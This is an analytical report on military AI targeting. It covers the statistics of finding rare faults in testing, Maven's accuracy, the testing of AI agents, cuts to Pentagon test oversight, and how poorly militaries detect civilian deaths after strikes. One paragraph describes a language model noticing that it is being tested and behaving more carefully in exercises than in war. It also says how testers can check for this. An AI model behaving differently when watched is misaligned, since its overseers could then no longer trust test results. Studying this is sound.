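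An army that gave up autonomous weapons that target people could still use autonomous defences against enemy drones and missiles, because those are objects. Its soldiers might still face an enemy with weapons they lacked, so the worry about rivals is a serious objection to this ban. It is a much weaker objection to a ban on unpredictable weapons, because the law applies whatever the enemy does and such weapons also endanger the army that uses them. Whether other countries comply has no bearing on whether the Pentagon should track Americans without a legal basis.

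One valid objection to bans on autonomous weapons is that they leave decision-support systems untouched. The ICRC's proposed bans would not cover Lavender or Gospel, and Just Security notes that most military AI likely to affect civilians falls outside the Senate's prohibitions. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow, while human analysts did so 84% of the time. Maven would presumably have failed Slotkin's error-rate test, but that test applies only to autonomous weapons.

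This makes the bans incomplete rather than mistaken. The gap becomes serious if militaries respond to a ban by adding an officer who has five seconds to press a button. The weapon would then be permitted, even though the argument from risk and the moral objection would both still apply.

Human Rights Watch's moratorium would close the gap, but it is difficult to say when AI is the "basis" of a decision. An analyst might use AI to sort satellite images and then verify each one, a practice that Just Security says adds few risks. The condition that software must not outpace its users may be easier to enforce, because an inspector could count how many suggested targets each officer handles in an hour.

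## How much testing can reveal before fielding

Testing finds common faults easily. If a drone picks the wrong target in one engagement out of ten, it has only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 tests without a mistake. Faults that appear once in thousands of engagements, or only under conditions nobody created on the test range, are much harder to find. A military can settle most questions of safety before fielding if competent testing leaves few such faults, but if many remain, civilians depend heavily on what the military does afterwards.

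### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a fault has the same chance, *p*, of appearing in every engagement, and engineers run *n* independent tests under the conditions of real use. The chance that the fault appears in none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Take a system that attacks the wrong object once in 2,000 engagements. This rate is hypothetical. A thousand tests would miss the fault about 61% of the time:

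(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

Engineers can put an upper limit on *p* even if no test fails. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate at which *n* tests in a row would all pass only 5% of the time, which they find by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p* the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault appears in fewer than 3 engagements per 1,000. That limit is still six times the hypothetical rate of 1 in 2,000. To lower it to that rate, they need about 6,000 tests without a failure, or about 9,500 if one test fails.

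Testers can run image software on 6,000 pictures quickly if someone has already labelled them correctly. Flying a drone 6,000 times against realistic targets is much harder, especially if each attack destroys the drone. Strictly speaking, testers must also restart the count whenever engineers change the software.

### Rare faults at the pace of the Iran war

A fault this rare might never appear in an army that carries out a few dozen attacks a year. Recent air campaigns have been far larger. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) estimated that the United States and Israel hit about 4,000 targets in Iran in the first 100 hours of the war, more than the American-led coalition hit in its first six months of bombing Islamic State. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in wars, used the two militaries' announcements and assumed that Israel kept up its first-day pace.

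By 6 April, the eve of the ceasefire, the United States had hit more than 13,000 targets, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). The Jerusalem Post puts the Israeli total at around 4,000 over 38 days. The two countries together hit about 17,000 targets in some 40 days. If software with the hypothetical fault had selected all of them, and nobody had caught its mistakes, about 8.5 attacks would have gone wrong, two of them in the first 100 hours.

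This calculation illustrates scale and is not an estimate of the number of errors in Iran. The two governments have not said how many targets came from software. But AI played some part. Just Security cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that a version of the chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven during strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

The total also depends on what the militaries count. One target can be an entire base, and Israel's 4,000 targets involved about 10,800 attacks. Counting those attacks instead would raise the expected failures to about 12. Some official figures are hard to reconcile. AFP's *US, Israel hit more than 15,000 targets in Iran war* (2026) reports that Hegseth said on 13 March that the two air forces had already struck over 15,000 targets, which would leave few for the weeks of bombing that followed. *Between Missiles and Repression*, by the Iranian human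 rights news agency HRANA, documents 12,798 separate attacks but does not present that as a full count.

The table uses 17,000 engagements as a round figure for a large campaign and shows how the problem changes with the fault rate.

| Hypothetical chance per engagement | Chance that 1,000 tests miss the fault | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence that the rate is no higher | Expected failures in 17,000 engagements |
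|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | About 300 | 170 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | About 6,000 | 8.5 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 95% | About 60,000 | 0.85 |

Even a system that has completed 6,000 tests without a failure could cause those 8.5 failures, because the tests rule out only higher failure rates. To be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in such a campaign, engineers would need about 51,000 tests without a failure.

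### When the tests do not resemble use

These figures hold only if the tests resemble the system's actual use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a proposal for testing AI, argues that every important input must appear in the tests in the same proportion as in use. Engineers often use combinatorial testing to cover many combinations of conditions in few tests, but the results do not give a valid failure rate unless the engineers also know how common each combination is in the field.

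The failure rate measured in testing can be far from the rate in the field, as Kwik's hypothetical drones show. Suppose the software misreads the traditional clothing half the time when it sees the pattern from the bad angle. If one test picture in 1,000 shows the pattern from that angle, the software fails once in 2,000 tests. In a region where one encounter in 20 presents the same view, it fails once in 40, which is 50 times as often. Doubling the number of tests with the same mix of pictures would only make the estimate of the first rate more precise. This is an example of distribution shift, which can occur even when neither the software nor the enemy has changed.

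Ten pictures of the pattern from the bad angle would expose the fault with 99.9% probability, but only if someone thought to take them. Testers therefore need deliberately difficult cases to find faults and a representative sample to measure how often faults occur. If they combine the results into a single percentage, nobody can tell from it how often a unit in the field should expect the system to fail.

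In early tests of Maven, years before its current version, its accuracy on tanks fell from 60% to 30% in snow, which shows how much conditions matter. Human analysts managed 84%. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the 60% for "objects" and says the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Just Security does not say how many pictures the testers used or whether Maven and the analysts saw the same ones. Still, a hundred pictures each would be enough to establish a gap of 24 percentage points, so ordinary testing can find this weakness before anyone relies on the software.

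The result for snow is more worrying because testers would find it only if they thought to test in snow. A unit that knew only the overall figure would have expected twice the accuracy it got in winter. These percentages also leave out how often Maven mistook a civilian vehicle for a tank, which matters more to civilians than how many tanks it missed.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described another failure, this time in an experimental program that had learned from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90% in the title was the program's confidence in its answers, not an accuracy measured in any test. The 25% came from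 a test, although Military Times has since described it as accuracy "in real conditions". Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the test cannot show which change caused the failure.

The program's overconfidence could do more harm than its low accuracy. A military might let software handle high-confidence cases and send the rest to an analyst. This works if the software's confidence drops on unfamiliar data. This program's confidence did not drop, so many of its mistakes would not have reached an analyst.

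More data would help, but some kinds are scarce. A carmaker can photograph pedestrians from every angle, while an air force may have thousands of overhead pictures of a Russian missile launcher and hardly any from the ground. Engineers fill the gap with synthetic data, meaning pictures they generate from real ones. If the synthetic pictures used for training and testing share the same flaw, the software can pass its tests and still fail on a real launcher.

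Repeated testing can mislead when engineers use the results to adjust the system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that is trained on pictures from many climates but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time it fails a test, engineers adjust it and try again. It gets better in those conditions but may get worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical pictures. Such adjustments also undermine the 3/*n* rule, because if engineers have tuned a system until it passes a particular set of 6,000 tests, those tests are no longer 6,000 independent chances for it to fail. The engineers need new tests that nobody has used for tuning.

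### Enemies, crews and other machines

An enemy can make a rare fault common. Once soldiers learn that tyres hide a tank from a drone, as in McKee and Colclough's scenario, they will put tyres on all their tanks. The drone's failure rate then depends on how quickly they learn and copy the trick, which can't be measured by tests in which the opponent never adapts. Civilians are in more danger if the trick attracts the drone instead, because an enemy could place a cheap decoy beside an apartment block and let the attacker kill the residents.

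A good red team, meaning testers who play the enemy, will find some of these tricks, but it has only weeks and a limited budget. A real enemy can keep looking for the whole war and has a stronger motive.

Other failures happen only when several systems and people go wrong together. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including how the system classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the Tornado's failure to broadcast an identification signal.

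If four such conditions each held independently on one flight in ten, all four would coincide on one flight in 10,000. Engineers who tested the radar, the firing rules and the aircraft's transmitter separately could find each acceptable and never see the combination. The Patriot used older technology than the neural networks in recent weapons, so the case is evidence about complicated systems in general.

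People also behave differently on a test range than in combat. Test crews usually know that no one is shooting at them, and they often have more time and sleep. Fatigue and haste can strengthen automation bias, so a crew that caught 90% of the software's errors in a trial might catch far fewer in the third week of a war. If the software makes 20 errors a day, two get through when the crew catches 90% of them and eight get through when it catches 60%, even though the software hasn't changed.

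Operators may also refuse to use a system. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier trials in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could help. A laboratory test of that assistant would have measured help that the pilot never received in flight.

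### AI agents and models that recognise a test

In the more recent Air Force tests named in that article's title, AI for targeting produced hallucinations, meaning false answers that a model presents as fact. These errors are harder to count than missed tanks, because whether a picture contains a tank is a matter of fact, while competent officers can disagree about whether a battle plan is sound. Testers therefore need experts to judge many of the answers, which makes running thousands of tests expensive.

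AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools, are even harder to test. In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to assess how far they can be relied on for AI agents. It identifies eight assumptions behind these practices, all of which agents weaken. These include the assumptions that a system behaves the same way when a test is repeated and that its parts work the same way together as they do alone. The study analyzes methods and draws on expert interviews, so it explains how test results could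 mislead but does not measure how often they do.

Small errors can add up over a long chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time, if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Because each step's output becomes the next step's input, a wrong location in step 3 might also make later errors more likely.

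An agent with a memory can change even if nobody updates it. After a week of reading reports from one sector, it may answer the same question differently. Richard and colleagues add that some agents create others after the tests are over, so testers may never have seen the combination in use. If agents hand tasks to one another, an error can also spread further before a person can notice it.

A language model may also detect that it is being tested. Military exercises contain clues, such as invented countries, tidy messages and names that appear in published training material. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects such clues will do better in the exercise than in war. More tests of the same kind would only confirm how it behaves in exercises. Unlike distribution shift, this problem could mislead testers who copied the battlefield almost perfectly but left one clue. There is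 little public evidence on whether military models behave differently when they detect a test. Testers can look for this by comparing a model's answers to real messages from past operations with its answers to invented messages on the same subject.

### What simulation, trials and limited first use can recover

Simulation is the cheapest way to run large numbers of tests. Engineers can put a virtual drone through a million encounters, vary the light, weather and angle, and create dangerous situations without hurting anyone. A million runs without a failure suggest that the failure rate in the simulation is below about 3 in a million. The rate in the real world could be much higher, because the simulation includes only the conditions someone has programmed. For example, a simulation will not reveal the fault in Kwik's drones if it omits the traditional clothing that triggers the fault or renders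 the clothing too crudely.

Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that covers every aspect of a battlefield, particularly where civilians come and go. They also warn that developers may improve technical performance while neglecting what the law requires. Counting how many tanks a drone hits in a simulation is much easier than scoring whether an attack was proportionate, which depends on the military advantage a commander expected and on who was nearby.

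Realistic trials use real sensors, weather, crews and opponents, so they can reveal problems that a simulation may omit, such as a camera icing up or operators misunderstanding a warning. But trials are usually few. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise by the 18th Airborne Corps in which AI picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that the parts could work together, but one success on its own rules out only failure rates above 95%.

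Even after 200 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1.5%, which would mean 255 failures in 17,000 engagements. Trials are better for finding kinds of failure that nobody had considered than for proving that failures are rare. Engineers can then reproduce each failure they find thousands of times in simulation.

Most trials also lack civilians. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence, and an assessment of how people and the system work together. Just Security calls this the most comprehensive testing framework in this year's Senate bills, but criticises the bills in general for specifying little about what a successful test should demonstrate. This matters because a test that measures only the share of tanks found would reward a developer for loosening the software's criteria, which can raise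 that share but will usually make the software mistake more lorries and tractors for tanks.

Limited first use tests the software in the real setting, which a test range cannot provide. It is safest if the software has no influence on attacks. Analysts can do their usual work while the software makes its own suggestions in the background, and someone compares the two later. An autonomous drone could fly unarmed and record what it would have struck. This takes labour, because someone has to find out what was really there to identify the mistakes. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each suggestion, 6,000 suggestions take 1,000 hours, or about a week's work for 25 people, which is modest for a system that may help to select thousands of targets.

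Maven was first used in the field in December 2017, when its software labelled people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone over the Middle East to help intelligence analysts. A few days into the trials, it was right about 60% of the time. Just over a week after it started, and after several software updates, it reached about 80%, according to a Defense One article reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017). Engineers had learned something in the field that they had not learned in eight months of development. But this accuracy may not carry over to other areas, because the engineers were adjusting the system to one drone's video over one area.

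Some Air Force leaders would also limit what AI does after that first period. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an official named Cropsey argues for narrow uses in which operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. An officer who knows a stretch of front can often spot an absurd suggestion about it. Intuition helps less with plausible errors, such as when the software labels a warehouse a weapons store, and operators may not have time to apply it in a campaign that hits 1,000 targets a day.

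Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents. They do not think current evidence can support a broad claim that an agent system is safe, but they think testers with mature methods could support narrower claims about a bounded mission or about how much results vary from run to run. They would also give test evidence an expiry date and make a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A military would then have to retest an agent when the evidence expired, even if nobody had reported a problem.

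### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

How much testing can reveal before fielding depends largely on whether someone independent of a weapon's developers can insist on hard tests. In the United States, that is the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The armed services run most tests themselves, while the director's office oversees the testing and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after failures that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam.

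In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The group covering cyber assessments was back to nine posts out of ten, but the group covering land warfare had five out of 19. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 within a year, although GAO found that several factors contributed.

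Hegseth said some of the work of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office was redundant and slowed delivery of the best systems to soldiers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. His criticism has some merit, since extra oversight can take time without finding anything, and GAO agrees that the changes to the office streamlined some processes. Former officials told Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

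GAO found that the staff who remained after the cuts took on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also had no access to the central store of test data for about two months, because the cuts had ended contract support from the institute that manages it. In a letter urging Hegseth to reverse the cuts, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's warning that weapons could reach soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls".

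An undocumented shortfall in an AI system can be worse than a known one. A commander who knows that a drone fails in snow can ground it in winter, but has no such warning if nobody tested the drone in snow or nobody recorded the result. This does not prove that any particular AI system has been fielded with an undetected dangerous fault, and with fewer people checking, such a fault would also be harder to prove.

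Some projects bypass the office. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a faster acquisition route for prototypes and rapid fielding. GAO reported concerns that the services might be using such routes to escape operational testing. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether Congress should put these efforts explicitly under the office's authority. Congress had told the office to report within 60 days on how the cuts affected testing, and by May the report was overdue.

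The public can now see less as well, because the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. In December 2025, GAO recommended that Pentagon policy require repeated rounds of testing, regular input from users and digital twins, which are virtual copies of a weapon for simulation. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. According to the Office of Senator Warren, it had not addressed any of them by mid-August.

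## Whether militaries notice harm to civilians after a strike

A military can correct a fault that testing missed only if it notices the harm the fault causes. Someone has to look at the result of the strike, take in reports from people on the ground, judge whether civilians died, compare the case with others and trace the harm to the software's output. If one of these steps fails, the fault may stay hidden. Most of the public evidence on how well these steps work comes from American air strikes whose targets were chosen without AI, but many of the obstacles, such as roofs that hide bodies from cameras, don't depend on how the target was chosen.

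### What cameras see from the air

After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment to find out whether it had the intended effect on its target. The commander needs the answer quickly to decide whether to strike again. Surveillance aircraft are scarce, so once the target is destroyed they usually move on to the next target. Congress ordered an independent study of these procedures, which the research organisation RAND carried out. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) found that the assessments generally did not look into the effect on civilians unless someone reported harm.

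Since 2019, a Pentagon instruction has also required commanders to have collateral damage assessed after a strike. This was previously optional. Analysts compare the damage outside the target with the estimate they made before the attack. This can reveal that a blast reached the house next door, but it is much less useful if the target was misidentified. If software labeled a family's home as a weapons store and a missile destroyed it, the analysts would record a successful strike on a weapons store with no damage around it.

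Video of a strike is often poor evidence of who died. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, studied more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The video often lasted only seconds or minutes, too short to show survivors climbing out of a collapsed building, or rescuers, who often waited for fear of a second strike. Smoke, trees and the covers over market stalls also hid people. After a strike on a motorcycle in June 2016, the military concluded from the video that two civilians had been injured. Reporters who visited the site found that five had died and four had been injured, most of them in places the camera could not see.

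McNerney and colleagues cite a study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010. In 19 of 21 cases, analysts using aerial video had missed civilian casualties that investigators later found on the ground. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be as low as 70%. The cases also may not be typical, since someone had a reason to send investigators. Even at 70%, footage that shows no bodies would be weak evidence that nobody died.

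Cameras detect harm to civilians better in the open than in buildings. A 2018 review by the Pentagon's Joint Staff examined 191 incidents from the campaign against Islamic State in which the military accepted that it had harmed civilians. Military sources had helped to identify all but 23 of them. Yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the military identified from 2015 to 2017. If both figures describe the same incidents, a military that relied on its own cameras would miss most of the casualties, because the incidents that only outsiders noticed had about ten times as many on average as the rest. McNerney and colleagues explain that military sources tend to catch small incidents involving people in the open or in vehicles, and to miss strikes on buildings, which usually kill more people.

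### Matching outside reports to strikes

Residents, journalists, social media users and organisations such as Airwars report harm from outside the military. Airwars prompted most of the assessments that Hathaway and Khan examined. Many witnesses never report anything. An Afghan man whose son died in an American strike on pine nut farmers said that his family would not know "where and how to file an official complaint", according to Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*.

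When a report of civilian harm arrives, an officer looks for a strike at the same place and time. If the logs show none, the officer usually closes the case without looking at any video. Hathaway and Khan found that more than half of the reports the military deemed "non-credible" were rejected because it had no record of a strike in the area. About another quarter were rejected because they lacked details, such as a specific location or a date within 48 hours.

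Many of these rejections may have been wrong, because the logs, which staff sometimes type by hand, are unreliable. One strike in Mosul was logged on the other side of the city, more than eight kilometres from the apartment complex that the aircraft had hit. For another strike, on a suspected explosives factory that was probably a cotton gin, the military gave Airwars a position more than 100 kilometres from the area named in its own file. Assessors rejected a report of dozens of deaths in Mosul's Shifa neighbourhood because they found no strikes there, then accepted a second report about the same attack.

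Officers also made mistakes that local knowledge would have prevented. After social media posts described a strike on a funeral, one officer searched the logs for strikes on the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the case. But Muslim funerals rarely take place in cemeteries, and the video attached to the report showed the entrance of a house.

Matching reports of harm to strikes is harder in a fast campaign, because more strikes fall close to any reported place and time. Assessors rejected an Airwars report of deaths in the Jadida district of Mosul on 17 March 2017 because they could not tell which of many strikes it described without the exact hour. A separate investigation established that a coalition strike in the district that day had killed more than 100 civilians sheltering in a building. In Iran this year, the United States and Israel hit about 425 targets a day on average. Software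 that speeds up targeting can therefore make its errors harder to find, unless the military also keeps better logs.

### Judging whether civilians died

If an officer finds a matching strike, a civilian harm assessment follows. Staff gather the video, messages and strike records, often from the unit that carried out the attack, and decide whether it is "more likely than not" that the strike killed or injured civilians. Officials told McNerney and colleagues that this means a probability of 51%.

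In practice the military often asked for more, especially after strikes on buildings. Assessors tended to treat a lack of bodies on video as a reason to reject a report. An invented example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that a neighbour's account makes it 60% likely that a strike on a house killed civilians. If video misses nine such cases in ten, and never shows bodies that are not there, footage without bodies lowers the probability only to about 57%:

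0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.57

A report of civilian deaths should still be accepted when no military photo or video confirms it. In March 2017, US forces bombed a school near Raqqa, Syria, that they believed about 30 Islamic State fighters were using. Assessors rejected the first reports of civilian deaths because no military photo or video confirmed them. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people, including relatives of the victims, and found that civilians had been living in the school.

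Sometimes assessors had little or no video to check. They closed a case from al-Bab in Syria, where a strike had reportedly killed 12 civilians, because they had neither footage nor message logs for the three strikes in the area. The public statement cited "insufficient information" without mentioning that the missing records were the military's own. In a Mosul case, an officer with only a few seconds of footage was about to reject a report. After several requests, the officer obtained the rest, which showed civilians caught in the blast.

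Units often assessed their own strikes. One special operations unit dismissed a report about a strike near Raqqa in a single paragraph, saying it had looked at its strikes and found no evidence of civilian casualties. The unit that carried out a strike has the best access to the facts, so assessors need its help, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. The developer of an AI system is in a similar position, since its engineers may be the only people who can explain an output.

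### How many deaths the official counts miss

American official counts have been far below those of outside organisations.

| Operation | Official count | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, first two years of the campaign against Islamic State | 152 deaths | At least 1,500 casualties (Airwars) |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 deaths | 490 to 1,118 deaths (Airwars) |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 deaths | 559 deaths (United Nations) |

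The first row, from Just Security, overstates the gap if Airwars' "casualties" include the injured. Airwars works largely from local news and social media and cannot see the military's strike records, so it may blame the coalition for a bomb that someone else dropped, or count a fighter as a civilian. The military knows more about where its bombs fell but much less about who was hit, so neither count is a reliable total.

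Comparing the two sides' findings on the same strike is more informative. Khan did this for an analysis that the New York Times published in December 2021, using Pentagon assessments she had sued to obtain. The reporting covered the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 cases it was possible to find the exact place and interview survivors or witnesses. The death toll found on the ground was nearly double the official one, even in incidents that the military had accepted.

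The Times also found that the military recorded mistaking civilians for fighters in only 4% of the cases it accepted. At the sites the newspaper visited, such misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. This is the most worrying result for AI, because when targeting software fails, it will often mistake civilians for fighters. A unit that believes it has killed fighters has no reason to look for civilians. A former senior official told Khan that inside the military "you would almost never know" that a target had been misidentified.

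The sample was small, and the sites that reporters can find and reach may differ from the rest. The true toll could also be higher than the newspaper's figure, which left out wives and children of Islamic State fighters, whose details were hard to verify. Hathaway and Khan used the same Pentagon records, so their article does not independently confirm the newspaper's results. They also read the files systematically and found that officials visited the site of the strike in only one of more than 1,300, and directly interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses in only one other. Just under 12% of the accepted incidents led to a full investigation.

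Full investigations were more thorough, though still mostly done from a distance. *In Search of Answers*, by the Center for Civilians in Conflict with Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, reviewed 228 investigations of reported civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015, and drew on interviews with officers, officials and outside experts. Investigators had spoken to civilian witnesses in 21.5% of the incidents and visited the site in 16%. Some who did not visit asked witnesses to meet them elsewhere or asked local partners to take photographs. The military rarely used these two good sources of evidence, witness interviews and site visits, but the percentages do not measure how often it reached the wrong conclusion.

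All these studies concern the United States, and their records end by January 2018, a few weeks after Maven's first use in the field, so they can't show how well the military detects errors made by AI. But AI does not help a camera detect people under a roof, and it lets militaries carry out more strikes than their assessors may be able to review. Better logs could make errors easier to detect, since software can record its part in a decision more fully than an officer can remember it.

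### Pooling reports from many units

In Kwik's invented drone case, commanders needed one another's reports to see that the software was at fault. Such pooling fails if units record too few of their mistakes. Suppose that ten platoons fly the same type of drone for a month. From past experience, each platoon expects 0.2 misidentifications in that time, or one every five months. If the errors are independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events. The chance that a platoon has at least one error by luck is about 18%:

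1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18

But suppose each of the ten platoons reports one error. The expected total was two, so the probability of ten or more by chance is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Headquarters should immediately suspect a common cause.

Now suppose that the military records only one case in five. The ten errors produce two reports, where ordinary bad luck would have produced 0.4 on average. The chance of two or more reports is then about 6%:

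1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.06

That evidence is too weak to justify grounding a fleet of drones. A headquarters watching 50 sound systems with the same expected number of reports would get about three false alarms this strong every month. The drones made just as many mistakes as before, but the reports no longer give a clear warning. A third report would lower the probability of a sound system producing at least that many to about 0.8%, but at this rate of recording, another report would take five more misidentifications on average.

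The 6% also assumes that headquarters knows how many cases it misses. If it thinks its records are complete, it will compare the two reports with the two errors it expected and conclude that the drones are working normally. If it records only one case in ten, roughly the rate at which air video detected civilian casualties in the Afghan cases, the ten errors will produce one report, when 0.2 would be expected from drones working normally. The chance of getting at least one report from such drones is again 18%, so headquarters learns no more from ten platoons than one commander could learn alone.

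A military gains little by sharing reports faster if it rarely finds out whom it has killed. Checking a random sample of strikes thoroughly would help by showing how many cases the ordinary process misses, and analysts could then correct their expectations. The sample would have to include strikes that looked successful, since misidentification goes unnoticed in those.

American records have also been hard to pool for other reasons. McNerney and colleagues found that commands and task forces stored their data in different systems. Some assessors could not open the classified network that held the official combat assessments. When a new system replaced the one that stored strike video, an official had to fly to another country to fetch a copy of the old database. In one case, a team of ten had to piece together three days of strikes to tell whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building.

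Hathaway and Khan note that the assessments had no standard boxes for marking the causes of an incident, so nobody could easily count how often each cause occurred. Many files were also incomplete. Investigators generally treated each case as a separate event, and even the people involved often never saw the findings. A military that wants to find faults in AI would need to sort cases by the software involved as well as by unit and place, because two platoons on different fronts may have only the AI model in common.

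### Records that connect a death to the software

Once assessors accept that a strike killed civilians, they still have to find out whether software contributed. The log of inputs and outputs that Kwik proposes would help, but an investigator also needs to know which version of the model was running and what its operator did.

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images, intercepted messages and other data, with their dates, and any question the operator typed | Whether the software had false or outdated information |
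| Outputs | The suggested target, the software's confidence and any warning it displayed | What the software told its user |
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and the threshold for suggesting a target | Whether engineers can reproduce the error, and which other units are exposed to it |
| Operator actions | What the operator opened, how long the check took, and what the operator changed, approved or rejected | Whether a person had a real chance to catch the error |

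A military might strike a family home that software labelled as a weapons store for several reasons. If the input was a photograph from three years earlier, when the building was a depot, the military needs to update its data. If the photograph was recent and the software misread it, engineers need to examine the model. If the software displayed a warning that the officer dismissed after four seconds, the cause may lie in training, workload or the design of the screen. All three strikes would look the same from the air, and the suggested target in the log would be the same.

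Engineers can test the second explanation by giving the same photograph to the same version of the model. If they use a version updated since the strike, they may get a different answer and wrongly conclude that the model was never at fault. Many language models also use some randomness, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Unless the log includes the settings that control this randomness, engineers have to repeat the question many times and estimate how often the error occurs.

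The records also have to be linked. If the software log, the strike log and the civilian harm file use different reference numbers, an investigator may have all the evidence and still be unable to connect it. Logs should cover uneventful suggestions as well as those that lead to complaints. Otherwise, nobody can work out how many errors to expect, and the calculation for the ten platoons needs that number.

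Militaries would have to keep all this for years, because reports often arrive late. A strike hit a house in Mosul in January 2017, and Airwars first reported it that July. The New York Times later supplied the exact position and dozens of pages of evidence, but the military did not reopen the case until late 2018, and it rejected the report again in 2020. An AI model might go through many versions in three years, and if the system deleted its logs after 90 days, investigators would have no logs to examine.

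Several American bills would require some of these records. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill calls for documentation and audits of high-consequence uses of AI, and Senator Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. Just Security finds that the bills say little about which information investigators would need to reconstruct a decision influenced by AI, and that few specifically require anyone to monitor or report civilian harm, as opposed to technical failures. The incident repositories proposed in some of the bills would also miss some civilian harm if they recorded only technical failures, because a system can strike the wrong house without malfunctioning.

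Units may not follow a rule about keeping records. Military procedures already required units to preserve strike video when the officer in the Mosul case had so much trouble obtaining it, and the officer recommended only that they apply the existing rule. Automatic logging is more reliable because nobody has to remember to do it during a battle, but it works only if the military specifies it before buying the system.

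### The American civilian harm programme and its cuts

From 2022 the Pentagon tried to fix many of these problems through its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. The programme grew out of a review of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria that Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered during the first Trump administration, according to a briefing paper by CERL (2025), a centre for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania. The law article *Towards Accountability* (2024) credits research by journalists and non-governmental organisations with prompting the commitment that led to the programme's action plan.

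The programme covered the time before an attack as well as after it. It called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks to them (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, established in 2023, trained staff from military commands and other agencies, and had its own chief of civilian harm assessments. By January 2025 the center had 40 staff and expected to reach full capability by the end of that year.

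The centre had nine people left by the end of 2025, seven civilians and two members of the military. Turse (2026) took these figures from an unreleased Pentagon report in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Two defence officials told him that staffing was still at that level in July 2026. Officials also said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, including the strike on the school in Minab. The centre scrapped a database of civilian harm records, the kind of tool needed to pool such records.

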